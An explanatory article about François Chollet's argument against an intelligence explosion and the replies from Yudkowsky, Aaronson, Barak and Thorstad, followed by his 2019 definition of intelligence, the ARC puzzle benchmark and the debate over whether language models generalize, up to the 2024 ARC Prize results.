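# François Chollet on measuring intelligence and the case against an intelligence explosion

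## 2017: The argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible

François Chollet, born in 1989, is a French software engineer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. In March 2015 he released Keras, a free library that lets programmers assemble neural networks in a few lines of code. He joined Google about six months later to do research on computer vision. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* (2019) that after about a year he moved to the team behind TensorFlow, Google's own software for neural networks, and built Keras into it.

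Outside software, Chollet is known for three claims. In 2017 he argued that AI could not set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each system designs a better successor. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and published a puzzle test to measure it. He also denied for years that large language models (LLMs) are generally intelligent. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, often with further training to follow instructions and to reason. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet* (2024), he objected that others were "confusing skill and intelligence".

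Chollet uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's output improves the system itself, as when AI helps to build the next AI. Chollet accepts that such processes exist, but in 2017 he disputed that they accelerate uncontrollably.

### Good's machine and the "seed AI"

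The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make.

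Good's argument supports the step from one machine to a better one, but an explosion also requires the improvements to keep coming quickly. In this passage, Good doesn't estimate how hard each improvement would be compared with the last, and most of the later dispute is about this omission.

In late 2017 Chollet published an online essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", arguing against a more recent version of the idea, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had named "seed AI" in 1998. Chollet described it as a system with problem-solving abilities slightly above the human level, which starts designing better AIs and soon overtakes people by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky responded with a point-by-point rebuttal, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in which he accepted this description as more or less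 what he had meant. He considered only whether Chollet's arguments against an explosion were valid, and did not try to make the whole case for one.

### No free lunch

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving algorithm beats random chance across all possible problems. He also observed that every intelligent system we know is specialised. A Go program is specialised in Go, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. He reasoned that if intelligence exists only relative to some set of problems, one cannot simply increase it.

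To see how the theorem works, suppose a coin has landed heads three times and someone must predict the fourth flip. If every sequence of four flips is equally likely, the fourth flip is as likely to be heads as tails, and the earlier flips don't help. A longer record or a cleverer rule wouldn't help either, because for every possible world in which a pattern continues, there is another with the same history in which it breaks, and the theorem gives both the same weight.

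The computer scientist Scott Aaronson seized on this. Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post of December 2017, called the theorem a trivial statement about random problems, and wrote that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky spelled the objection out. We do not live in a world where all sequences are equally likely, and in an ordered world some methods really are more general than others. He compared several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

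- A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails it still gives tails one chance in six. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can learn a 7% coin too.
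- A person can also spot that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, and predict each flip with near certainty, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-in-three chance of heads.
- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can carry out, favours whichever short programs fit the data, and would learn any pattern that a short program can generate.

Each method works in a wider range of worlds than the one before, and does only slightly worse if the coin is fair. Humans are likewise more general than octopuses, in the practical sense that humans have walked on the Moon.

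Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) later strengthened this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measured order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a theorem that weights all data equally is mostly about noise. Real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed heavily. They also reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, fed them to networks designed for vision, and found that the networks still generalised. A single learner that favours simple explanations can do well in fields it wasn't designed for.

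The theorem therefore does not support Chollet's conclusion. His observation about specialisation is stronger, and he kept a milder version of it, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast that all intelligent systems have some generality but that humans have little working memory and plan badly over years. The point is still made today: according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported that when LeCun, an AI researcher, dismissed the idea of general intelligence in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". Hassabis granted that the theorem constrains any finite system. But Good's argument does not need a universal mind,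 because a machine specialised in designing AI would be enough.

### Bodies, culture and genius

Chollet's second argument was that a "brain in jar" cannot be made arbitrarily intelligent, because mind, senses and environment have to develop together. He suggested that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations of hands and a moving head. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never acquire language. Improving the brain alone, he argued, would be like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting more goods.

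Yudkowsky agreed that a mind with general ability needs some experience to acquire a particular skill, but he denied that this showed how much. An AI might need only three days to master an octopus's body, too short a delay to matter. He also didn't think feral children showed how much of intelligence lies in culture. Human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them, just as it had no reason to produce a visual system that could develop without light in infancy.

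His main example was Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, started from a large collection of human games, the accumulated culture of Go. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days and reached a level far above any human. This is a clear counterexample to any general rule that a machine must learn from human culture to surpass it. It carries less weight for science or engineering, because the rules of Go fit inside a computer and a program can practice quickly, whereas a chemist has to wait for the experiment. Chollet later partly conceded the point. Asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether ability could grow exponentially on a specific kind of task, he said it was probably possible "to some extent".

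Chollet's third argument was that if the brain were what limits problem-solving, people with very high IQs would solve problems once thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they do not. He later gave the example of Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk had he not come across the right problem at the right time. Chollet argued that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person.

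Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, was more sympathetic. On the blog Windows on Theory, he agreed that intelligence alone has rarely given individuals great influence, and cited the sad career of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he argued that an AI could be a simulated population of average people rather than a lone genius, and that such a population, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery.

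Yudkowsky objected that the sample was too small. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. It also could not have contained complex machinery that other brains lack. If a new ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for evolution to build on. All humans are therefore close together in the space of possible minds, and the differences among them set no upper limit on intelligence. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket either, but that would have been a poor reason to rule out a Moon landing. Chollet's point holds for human careers but does not limit what machines can do.

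### Who designs an AI?

Chollet's fourth argument started from the fact that no individual can build an AI from scratch. He described civilisation as a problem-solving system made up of billions of brains working over thousands of years with books, computers and mathematics, and argued that this system will produce superhuman AI. A single superhuman AI, like a single person, could not design something more intelligent than itself. It would join the collective effort, and better tools would continue to help make better tools, as they always have.

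This is hard to fault as history, and Barak also expected progress to come from using tools to make better tools. The argument is weaker when it draws conclusions about a lone AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that it assumes no single agent can go much further on a problem than civilisation has, and that chess computers had already disproved this. He also recalled a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. He argued that human minds combine badly because speech is such a slow way to communicate.

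Chollet went further and wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which every AI researcher is sped up a thousandfold but their computers are not. Progress might then be only 50 times faster, he argued, because experiments would still take time, but it would surely speed up. His figures were guesses, but the example shows that a severe bottleneck can still leave room for a large acceleration. The contrast between one AI and a whole civilisation also matters less than Chollet supposed, because Yudkowsky was willing to count a hundred cooperating programs as a single agency.

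### Bottlenecks and the pace of science

Chollet's fifth argument addresses the gap in Good's. He wrote that self-improving systems are common. Better robots make better robots, for example, and larger empires can conquer more. None of these systems explodes, because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Science is the nearest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Its inputs, such as researchers and computing power, have grown exponentially, but Chollet judged that its output has been linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

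Chollet had worked this out five years earlier in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), where he modelled a field of science as a pool of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with a fixed amount of effort available, and each takes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can complete with it. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called the decline exponential, though these three figures do not fall by a constant ratio. The decline also results partly from the model's finite pool of discoveries. He acknowledged that with unlimited discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort.

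He then replaced the researchers with an AI that applies each discovery to itself. Every discovery makes it faster, but each is worth less than the one before by a constant factor, so the total gain in speed approaches a ceiling. After that the AI works at a steady pace on ever smaller findings, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could restore linear progress, "or even better" if they grew fast enough. Chollet also allowed that progress might be exponential for a while at the start, if enough big discoveries remained to be made.

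Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much research as the last (1, 2, 4, 8 units). If outside funders double the resources every period, progress continues at exactly one step per period. This matches Chollet's picture of science, in which inputs grow exponentially and output grows linearly. If the funders triple the resources every period instead, the pace settles at about 1.6 steps per period, which is faster but still steady.

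Things change when the steps themselves supply the resources, as they would if AI did the research. Costs still double, but now each step also multiplies the capacity to do research:

| Each step multiplies research capacity by | Time for step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 period | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 1 period | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 period | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

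Progress slows when capacity grows more slowly than cost, is linear when the two grow at the same rate, and accelerates when capacity grows faster. In the bottom row, infinitely many steps would fit into three periods, which in theory is an explosion. Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about which row describes AI. That is a question of measurement, which researchers took up seriously only later.

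In 2017 the evidence was indirect. To support his claim that science progresses linearly, Chollet cited work by Michael Nielsen on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Nielsen had asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over more than a century and found that the ratings stayed flat. Barak argued that scientific progress has been accelerating because its results feed back into its tools, but he offered examples and no measurements. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect a single unified agent to have.

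Yudkowsky objected much more strongly to Chollet's broader statement that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period. He replied that world GDP has grown in roughly that way because people work around bottlenecks. Yudkowsky was right on this point. Both observations can also be true, since whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the unit of measurement. If every step doubles the power of computers and each step takes a decade, progress is linear when counted in steps and exponential when measured in computing power.

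In his interview, Chollet suggested that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. If so, this also weakens his argument, because a trend that is partly chosen is weak evidence of what would happen if machines did the research and kept all the gains.

Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in the essay but thought it came nowhere near showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, as its title claimed. He considered Chollet's certainty as unwarranted as that of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the opposite view. By 2019 Chollet was making a weaker claim. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the argument was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he meant it to question a dominant narrative.

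### Thorstad's more careful version

The essay's argument about diminishing returns has lasted best, and the philosopher David Thorstad has made it more rigorous. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) does not rely on the essay's weaker arguments, and it grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would require extraordinary growth and that its defenders have not supplied the extraordinary evidence such a claim needs, though he does not call an explosion impossible.

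Even exponential growth is usually too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Yudkowsky's example of world GDP therefore refutes Chollet's claim about linear growth, but growth like that would not be an explosion. Most defenders of the intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the bottom row of the table. Such curves have misled people before: world population once seemed to follow one, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

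Thorstad's main evidence is that new ideas have become more expensive to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, and they made up the difference with more money and staff. Yudkowsky suggests that human institutions are at fault, but Thorstad replies that the easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the wary ones. Bottlenecks further limit the possible speedup. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster.

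Thorstad also looked for the premise that Good left out. The philosopher David Chalmers had stated it explicitly, claiming that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

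His argument about computing power is weaker. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and Go. But players' ratings in those games are on a logarithmic scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds.

Thorstad's case is also compatible with a good deal of rapid change. He grants that diminishing returns may pose no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. They become a serious problem when improvement has to continue through many orders of magnitude. But how many orders of magnitude a machine has gained depends on what counts as intelligence. Transistor counts are a poor measure, since by that standard computers became 33 million times more intelligent between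 1972 and 2022. As a better measure, Thorstad suggested the definition that Chollet had published in 2019.

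## 2019: Intelligence defined as efficient learning, and the first ARC test

Chollet published the definition in November 2019, in a 64-page paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to a habit among AI researchers of judging a system's intelligence by how well it does some task. A person who is good at chess must have learned the game within a limited lifetime, and could presumably have learned something else instead. Chess skill is therefore evidence of intelligence in a person, but not in a program. The programmer may have worked out how to play and written the results down as rules, and the finished program can't play Go.

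Developers can raise a system's skill without making it better at learning, by building in more knowledge or training it on more data. A Go program can practise on as many computer-generated games as its makers can pay for, while a human player has limited time to practise. ARC Prize, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024 to reward progress on his test, still warns that developers can "buy" skill in this way. In a 2020 interview Chollet compared intelligence to a company that can build a road between any two places, and skill to a single road.

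Chollet traced the confusion to two old views of the mind. Early AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky saw it as a collection of special-purpose programs and treated learning as little more than memorising. Many deep learning researchers lean towards the opposite view, that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns whatever its training data contain. Chollet thought that people start with some built-in knowledge and then go far beyond both that knowledge and their experience. A fair test would have to account for the built-in knowledge, the experience, and the ability to go beyond them.

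### Levels of generalization

To generalize is to cope with situations one hasn't met before. Chollet distinguished four levels:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local, or "robustness" | New cases of a familiar kind, within one task | A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs |
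| Broad, or "flexibility" | Surprises that its developers did not foresee, within one broad area | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in an open-ended range of areas | A cooking robot that teaches itself gardening in a couple of weeks |

Most machine learning aimed at the local level, where new cases resemble the training data. Humans reach the extreme level, since most of what people do in a day would have been unfamiliar to their ancestors a million years ago. Chollet added that a situation should be new to the developers as well as to the system, because if the developers anticipate it and prepare the system for it, they have done the adapting themselves.

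### The formula

Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

In his formal model, the system does not perform a task directly. It produces a "skill program" that does, much as a programmer produces a chess program. During training, the skill program responds to a series of situations, and the system uses the feedback to improve it. During evaluation, the finished program faces new situations without further help. The model uses these terms:

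- T is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks under consideration.
- θ is the skill threshold, the score that the skill program must reach in evaluation.
- ω is a weight for how much people value skill at the task.
- C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability.
- S is the shortest program that reaches the threshold.
- H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it receives x as input.

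H is the Kolmogorov complexity that came up in the no-free-lunch dispute. It lets Chollet express priors, experience and difficulty as fractions of the same solution:

- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. It is 0 if the system knows nothing relevant and 1 if the whole solution is already there.
- Experience: E adds up H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data) over every step of training, and divides the total by H(S). Only information that is both relevant and new to the system counts, so repeating an example adds nothing once the system has absorbed it.
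- Generalization difficulty: GD = H(S | best training solution and system at the start) / H(S). The "best training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. If that program would also pass the evaluation, GD is 0. If it offers no help and the system knows nothing relevant, GD is 1.

Intelligence over the scope is then

I = the average over all tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)],

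where the sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. In words, one divides generalization difficulty by priors plus experience, and averages the result over the tasks. Chollet also gave a version that replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

Invented numbers can illustrate the ratio, leaving aside the weights and threshold. Two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first uses experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2.0. The second uses experience of 0.5 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.0. A test of skill would rank them equal, but by Chollet's measure the first is twice as intelligent on this task. If a programmer wrote the complete solution into a third system, its priors would be 1. It would have nothing left to work out, so its generalization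 difficulty and score would both be 0 however well it performed.

Nobody can calculate these scores in practice. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, pointed out that no program can compute H in general, or even stay within a fixed margin of it. Program length also depends on the programming language. Suppose H(S) is 100 and the part that training leaves unexplained is 1, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that needs a million extra symbols for every program, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

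The change of language would distort comparisons between tasks more than comparisons between systems. H(S) is the divisor in all three fractions, so it cancels out of the ratio. P and E measure differences between program lengths, so the extra million cancels out of them and remains only in the numerator. Both systems in the example would get enormous scores, but the first would still score twice as high as the second. Between tasks, however, the million would far outweigh any difference in difficulty.

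Gurevich accepted that one could settle on a single language with little built-in information. He noted that Chollet proves no theorems with the formalism, and thought it was more an inspiration than a foundation. That seems right, since Chollet used the definition to derive guidelines for designing tests, and following them doesn't require calculating H. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant raised a more basic doubt by asking what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Answering that takes evidence, beyond the formula itself, that systems with high scores also do well elsewhere.

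### General, but only within a scope

Under the 2019 definition, intelligence always has a scope, wide or narrow. Chollet compared it to physical fitness. People who sprint well also tend to play football well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit, although no human can fly or live on the seabed. Scores on very different mental tests also correlate, which psychologists attribute to a common "g factor". Chollet took g to be the broadest human ability, not a sign that humans could solve anything. For instance, people easily sketch a nearly shortest route through a set of points but do badly at finding the longest one.

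This is consistent with the 2017 essay's denial of general intelligence only if "general" means "universal". It is much closer to Yudkowsky's position in MIRI's reply to the essay.

The definition also undercuts the essay's claim that one cannot simply increase intelligence. Within a fixed scope, a system that learns the same tasks from less information scores higher, and the formula does not cap scores at the human level. In 2020 Chollet said that humans were probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence, though he thought a limit likely exists, an idea he later developed.

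Chollet's choice of a human scope for his test has drawn criticism. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) argued that existing definitions are too anthropocentric for comparing people with machines, and proposed defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chollet argued that a comparison needs a common set of tasks and common starting knowledge, and that human ones are the natural choice when the aim is human-like intelligence. This is reasonable for that aim, but a low score cannot show that a machine lacks a very different kind of intelligence.

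Chen also criticised definitions of this type for assuming a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula avoids this assumption by adding up all the experience a system uses before it reaches the threshold. However, the ranking of two systems can still depend on the threshold chosen if one learns the basics quickly and the other overtakes it later.

### The design of ARC-AGI-1

Along with the definition, Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It resembles the pattern puzzles in IQ tests. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The output grid must be the right size, and every cell must be correct. Chollet originally allowed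 three attempts.

Instead of measuring priors, Chollet tried to make them the same for everyone. The tasks require no language and no knowledge of things like trees or dogs. They assume only "core knowledge", which according to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke humans have at birth or acquire very early:

- Objects: things hold together, persist, and can block or bump into one another.
- Goal-directedness: some objects pursue aims. Spelke found that babies as young as three months recognise this, for example when one dot chases another.
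- Numbers: people can count small sets and compare quantities.
- Basic geometry and topology: this includes distance, symmetry, and whether shapes connect.

One of the public tasks has five example pairs. This is one of them, with Y for yellow and a dot for black:

```
Input        Output

Y . Y        Y . Y . . . Y . Y
. . .        . . . . . . . . .
. Y .        . Y . . . . . Y .
             . . . . . . . . .
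             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . Y . Y . . .
             . . . . . . . . .
             . . . . Y . . . .
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as high as the input, so each input cell corresponds to a block of nine output cells. If the input cell is coloured, its block contains a small copy of the whole input. The other blocks are black. The test input has six orange cells, so the correct answer contains six copies, with 36 orange cells out of 81.

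Anyone can find this task and its answer online, so Chollet kept some of his 1,000 tasks hidden. He explained that if engineers could see the hidden tasks, they would solve them themselves and write the solutions into a program, and the intelligence shown would be the engineers' own. He also made every task different, so that nobody could write one procedure to generate them all. He wrote most of the tasks himself and found it slow, because a person can think of only so many new ideas in a day.

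### Does ARC measure what the definition describes?

ARC reports the percentage of tasks that a system solves, and nobody calculates the formula. If all test-takers brought only core knowledge and learned only from the example pairs, their priors and experience would be equal, and accuracy would be a fair substitute for efficiency. This is hard to guarantee, because developers can train a system on thousands of similar puzzles, and a language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet. The foundation's own report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), found that AI reasoning still depended on how well a model's knowledge covered the subject, and that this led to new forms of overfitting, in which a system does well on a particular test without gaining the general ability the test is meant to measure.

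The scores also revealed some information about the hidden tasks over time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions had used the same 100 private tasks and returned about 10,000 scores, which entrants could use to adjust their programs. They also found that the entries to the first competition, in 2020, had together solved 49% of those tasks. Most of these solutions came from brute force, with programs trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and his colleagues considered tasks that could be solved this way a flaw in the test, because they reward computing power.

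The formula does not support them in this, because it has no term for computing power. A program that tries a billion rules on three examples uses no more data than a person who sees the answer at once, so it scores well unless its programmers have built in much of the solution. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that one could also count computing time, energy or risk, but chose to focus on information. The omission matters in practice because systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test. The third version of the test partly fixes this. It counts how many moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game and compares the number with human results (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

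A correct grid does not prove that a system has understood the rule, because it may have found a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common assumption that accuracy is a good guide to competence, and compares three reasoning models with humans on similar puzzles, presented as text and as images. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a system that has solved an ARC task can apply the same rule to closely related cases. This objection follows from Chollet's definition, since a system that can apply a rule to only one grid has hardly learned a new skill.

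Chollet's choice of priors is also open to dispute. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) questions whether the human mind works with priors at all, and calls them a clumsy summary of what someone believes. That objection is fair if priors are probabilities assigned in advance, as in statistics, but Chollet means only the information a system starts with, and every system starts with some. Listing what humans start with is harder. Spelke's continuing research may add a system for social relationships. Even with a complete list, the test might not be equally fair to people and language models, because people see the yellow cells above as a shape, while the models often receive them as rows of numbers.

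At first, Chollet also had little evidence of how hard the tasks were for people. Two testers had solved 97% and 98% of the private tasks, but *Fast and flexible* (2021) pointed out that one highly sophisticated person had designed the whole test, so an average person might do no better than the programs. The study collected the first data on how people performed, using 40 of the public tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that defining general intelligence so closely around one class of puzzle, such as ARC's, may capture aptitude for those puzzles and little else. Chollet had already conceded much of this. His paper listed among ARC's weaknesses that he had not measured the generalization difficulty of the tasks, that they might not be diverse enough, and that nobody had yet shown that scores predict success at anything else. In 2020 he called ARC a work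 in progress and nowhere near perfect. He nevertheless predicted that by the time machines matched humans on ARC, they would probably be close to the human level in general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

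## 2020 to 2024: The claim that language models lack general intelligence, and the o3 result

For the next four years LLMs scored far below humans on ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet took this as evidence that they had no general intelligence. He gave the fullest version of his case in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Patel argued against it for about an hour.

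### Stored templates and new programs

Chollet described an LLM as a huge memory of small programs, or templates, learned from its training text. A prompt retrieves the template that fits, and the model applies it to the new details. This is enough for familiar kinds of problems, and Chollet was willing to call it reasoning. When no template fits, however, solving the problem requires building a new program from pieces of old ones, and he thought LLMs had very little ability to do that.

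His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with a shift of nine. Chollet inferred that the models had memorised particular cases, since a model that had learned the method could handle nine just as easily.

On this account, a larger model trained on more text has more templates and can do more things. Chollet expected this scaling to keep bringing gains, and thought LLMs might automate many jobs. But the world keeps changing, and nobody can store a template for every situation in advance. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, had more skills than earlier models but in his view "the same degree of generalization". He saw a neural network as a curve fitted to data, capable only of local generalization. In a talk that August, he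 also attributed the models' apparent progress on their weak points to brittle fixes by human annotators, according to the summary *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

Chollet argued that LLMs lacked program synthesis, the automatic search for a computer program that reproduces given examples. Two or three examples can be enough to find a rule that works on new cases. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so Chollet wanted neural networks to guide the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick the few moves worth calculating.

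He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it had caused other laboratories to stop publishing their best research and because excitement over its LLMs had drawn people and money away from other ideas.

### Patel's objections

Patel pointed out that leading models solved about 95% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Chollet called it a memorisation test. Patel objected that anyone would say a child who could solve any algebra problem had learned algebra, not memorised it. Chollet replied that people do memorise most of what they learn at school but can also do more.

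Google's Gemini 1.5 was a harder case for Chollet because it could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary. He assumed that it had drawn on a suitable template in its training data. He may have been right, but the same explanation could be given for any success, because outsiders can't check everything in a model's training data. ARC therefore mattered a great deal to his argument, since its hidden puzzles were supposed to match nothing in that data. He told Patel that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to something truly new to it.

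Chollet and Patel disagreed less than it first seemed. Chollet agreed that LLMs generalize to some degree, because a model with limited capacity has to compress what it learns into reusable pieces. They disagreed mainly about what it would take for LLMs to generalize further. Patel's more optimistic friends in AI also thought that scale alone would not be enough. They expected developers to add slow, deliberate reasoning to LLMs within a couple of years by rewarding lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly straightforward, while Chollet considered it "the very hard and unobvious part".

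### How LLMs and people scored

Chollet ran the first public ARC contest in 2020, partly to find out whether anyone could cheat the test. The contest, held on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute force. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1% and that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on the public tasks. After two more contests, the best score had reached only 33% by the end of 2023.

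Newer LLMs also did badly when testers simply showed them a puzzle and asked for the answer. ARC Prize tested them on the 400 public evaluation tasks and on 100 "semi-private" ones, which it had not published but had to send to the companies' servers:

| Model (2024) | Semi-private tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |

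These scores fit Chollet's account, but Patel suggested that having to read the grids as digits might partly explain them. Chollet answered that the grids were small, and that an LLM trained on some of the tasks could easily handle variations of them. This shows that an LLM can learn to read grids, but not that the models in the table read them well.

The human score in these comparisons was also unreliable. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, a figure based on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Patel doubted that they were typical of humanity. More seriously, they had done tasks from the public training set, which are much easier than the ones used to score AI systems. Nobody had measured the workers on the harder tasks, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that they would get around 70%. New York University researchers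 later gave each public evaluation task to ten workers, and at least one worker solved the task in 99% of cases. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well an average person does.

### The ARC Prize

Chollet and Knoop launched the ARC Prize on the day Patel released the interview, with more than $1 million in prize money. The first team to solve 85% of the 100 private tasks would win $500,000, later raised to $600,000. Winners had to publish their code. Each entry had 12 hours, or about seven minutes per task, on a single graphics chip with no internet access. These limits kept the tasks secret and discouraged brute force, but they also excluded the most powerful LLMs, which run only on their owners' servers. A separate leaderboard admitted those models and allowed up to $10,000 of computing per entry, about a thousand times as much as the main contest.

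By November, 1,430 teams had entered and nobody had reached 85%. MindsAI scored highest, with 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it kept its code private. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5%.

Both teams used test-time training. Most LLMs stop learning once their developers release them, but in test-time training, the program makes many altered copies of a puzzle's example pairs and trains the model further on these before it predicts the answer. It does this separately for each puzzle, so each one gets its own version of the model. Jack Cole of MindsAI had pioneered this approach for ARC. Chollet said that without the extra training, Cole's model scored only 1% or 2%.

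That gap is good evidence for Chollet's view that a frozen model lacked something important. He regarded test-time training as a form of program synthesis that reassembles pieces already in the model. But the pieces came from an LLM, which makes it harder to call LLMs an off-ramp. Cole had also trained his model beforehand on millions of computer-generated ARC-style puzzles. Chollet had told Patel that training on so many similar puzzles to anticipate the test would be cheating, so the scores overstate how well the models coped with novelty.

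The best entries combined direct prediction of the grid with program search. Each method alone reached about 40%, but the two methods tended to solve different tasks. One entry got 40% by brute-force search without an LLM.

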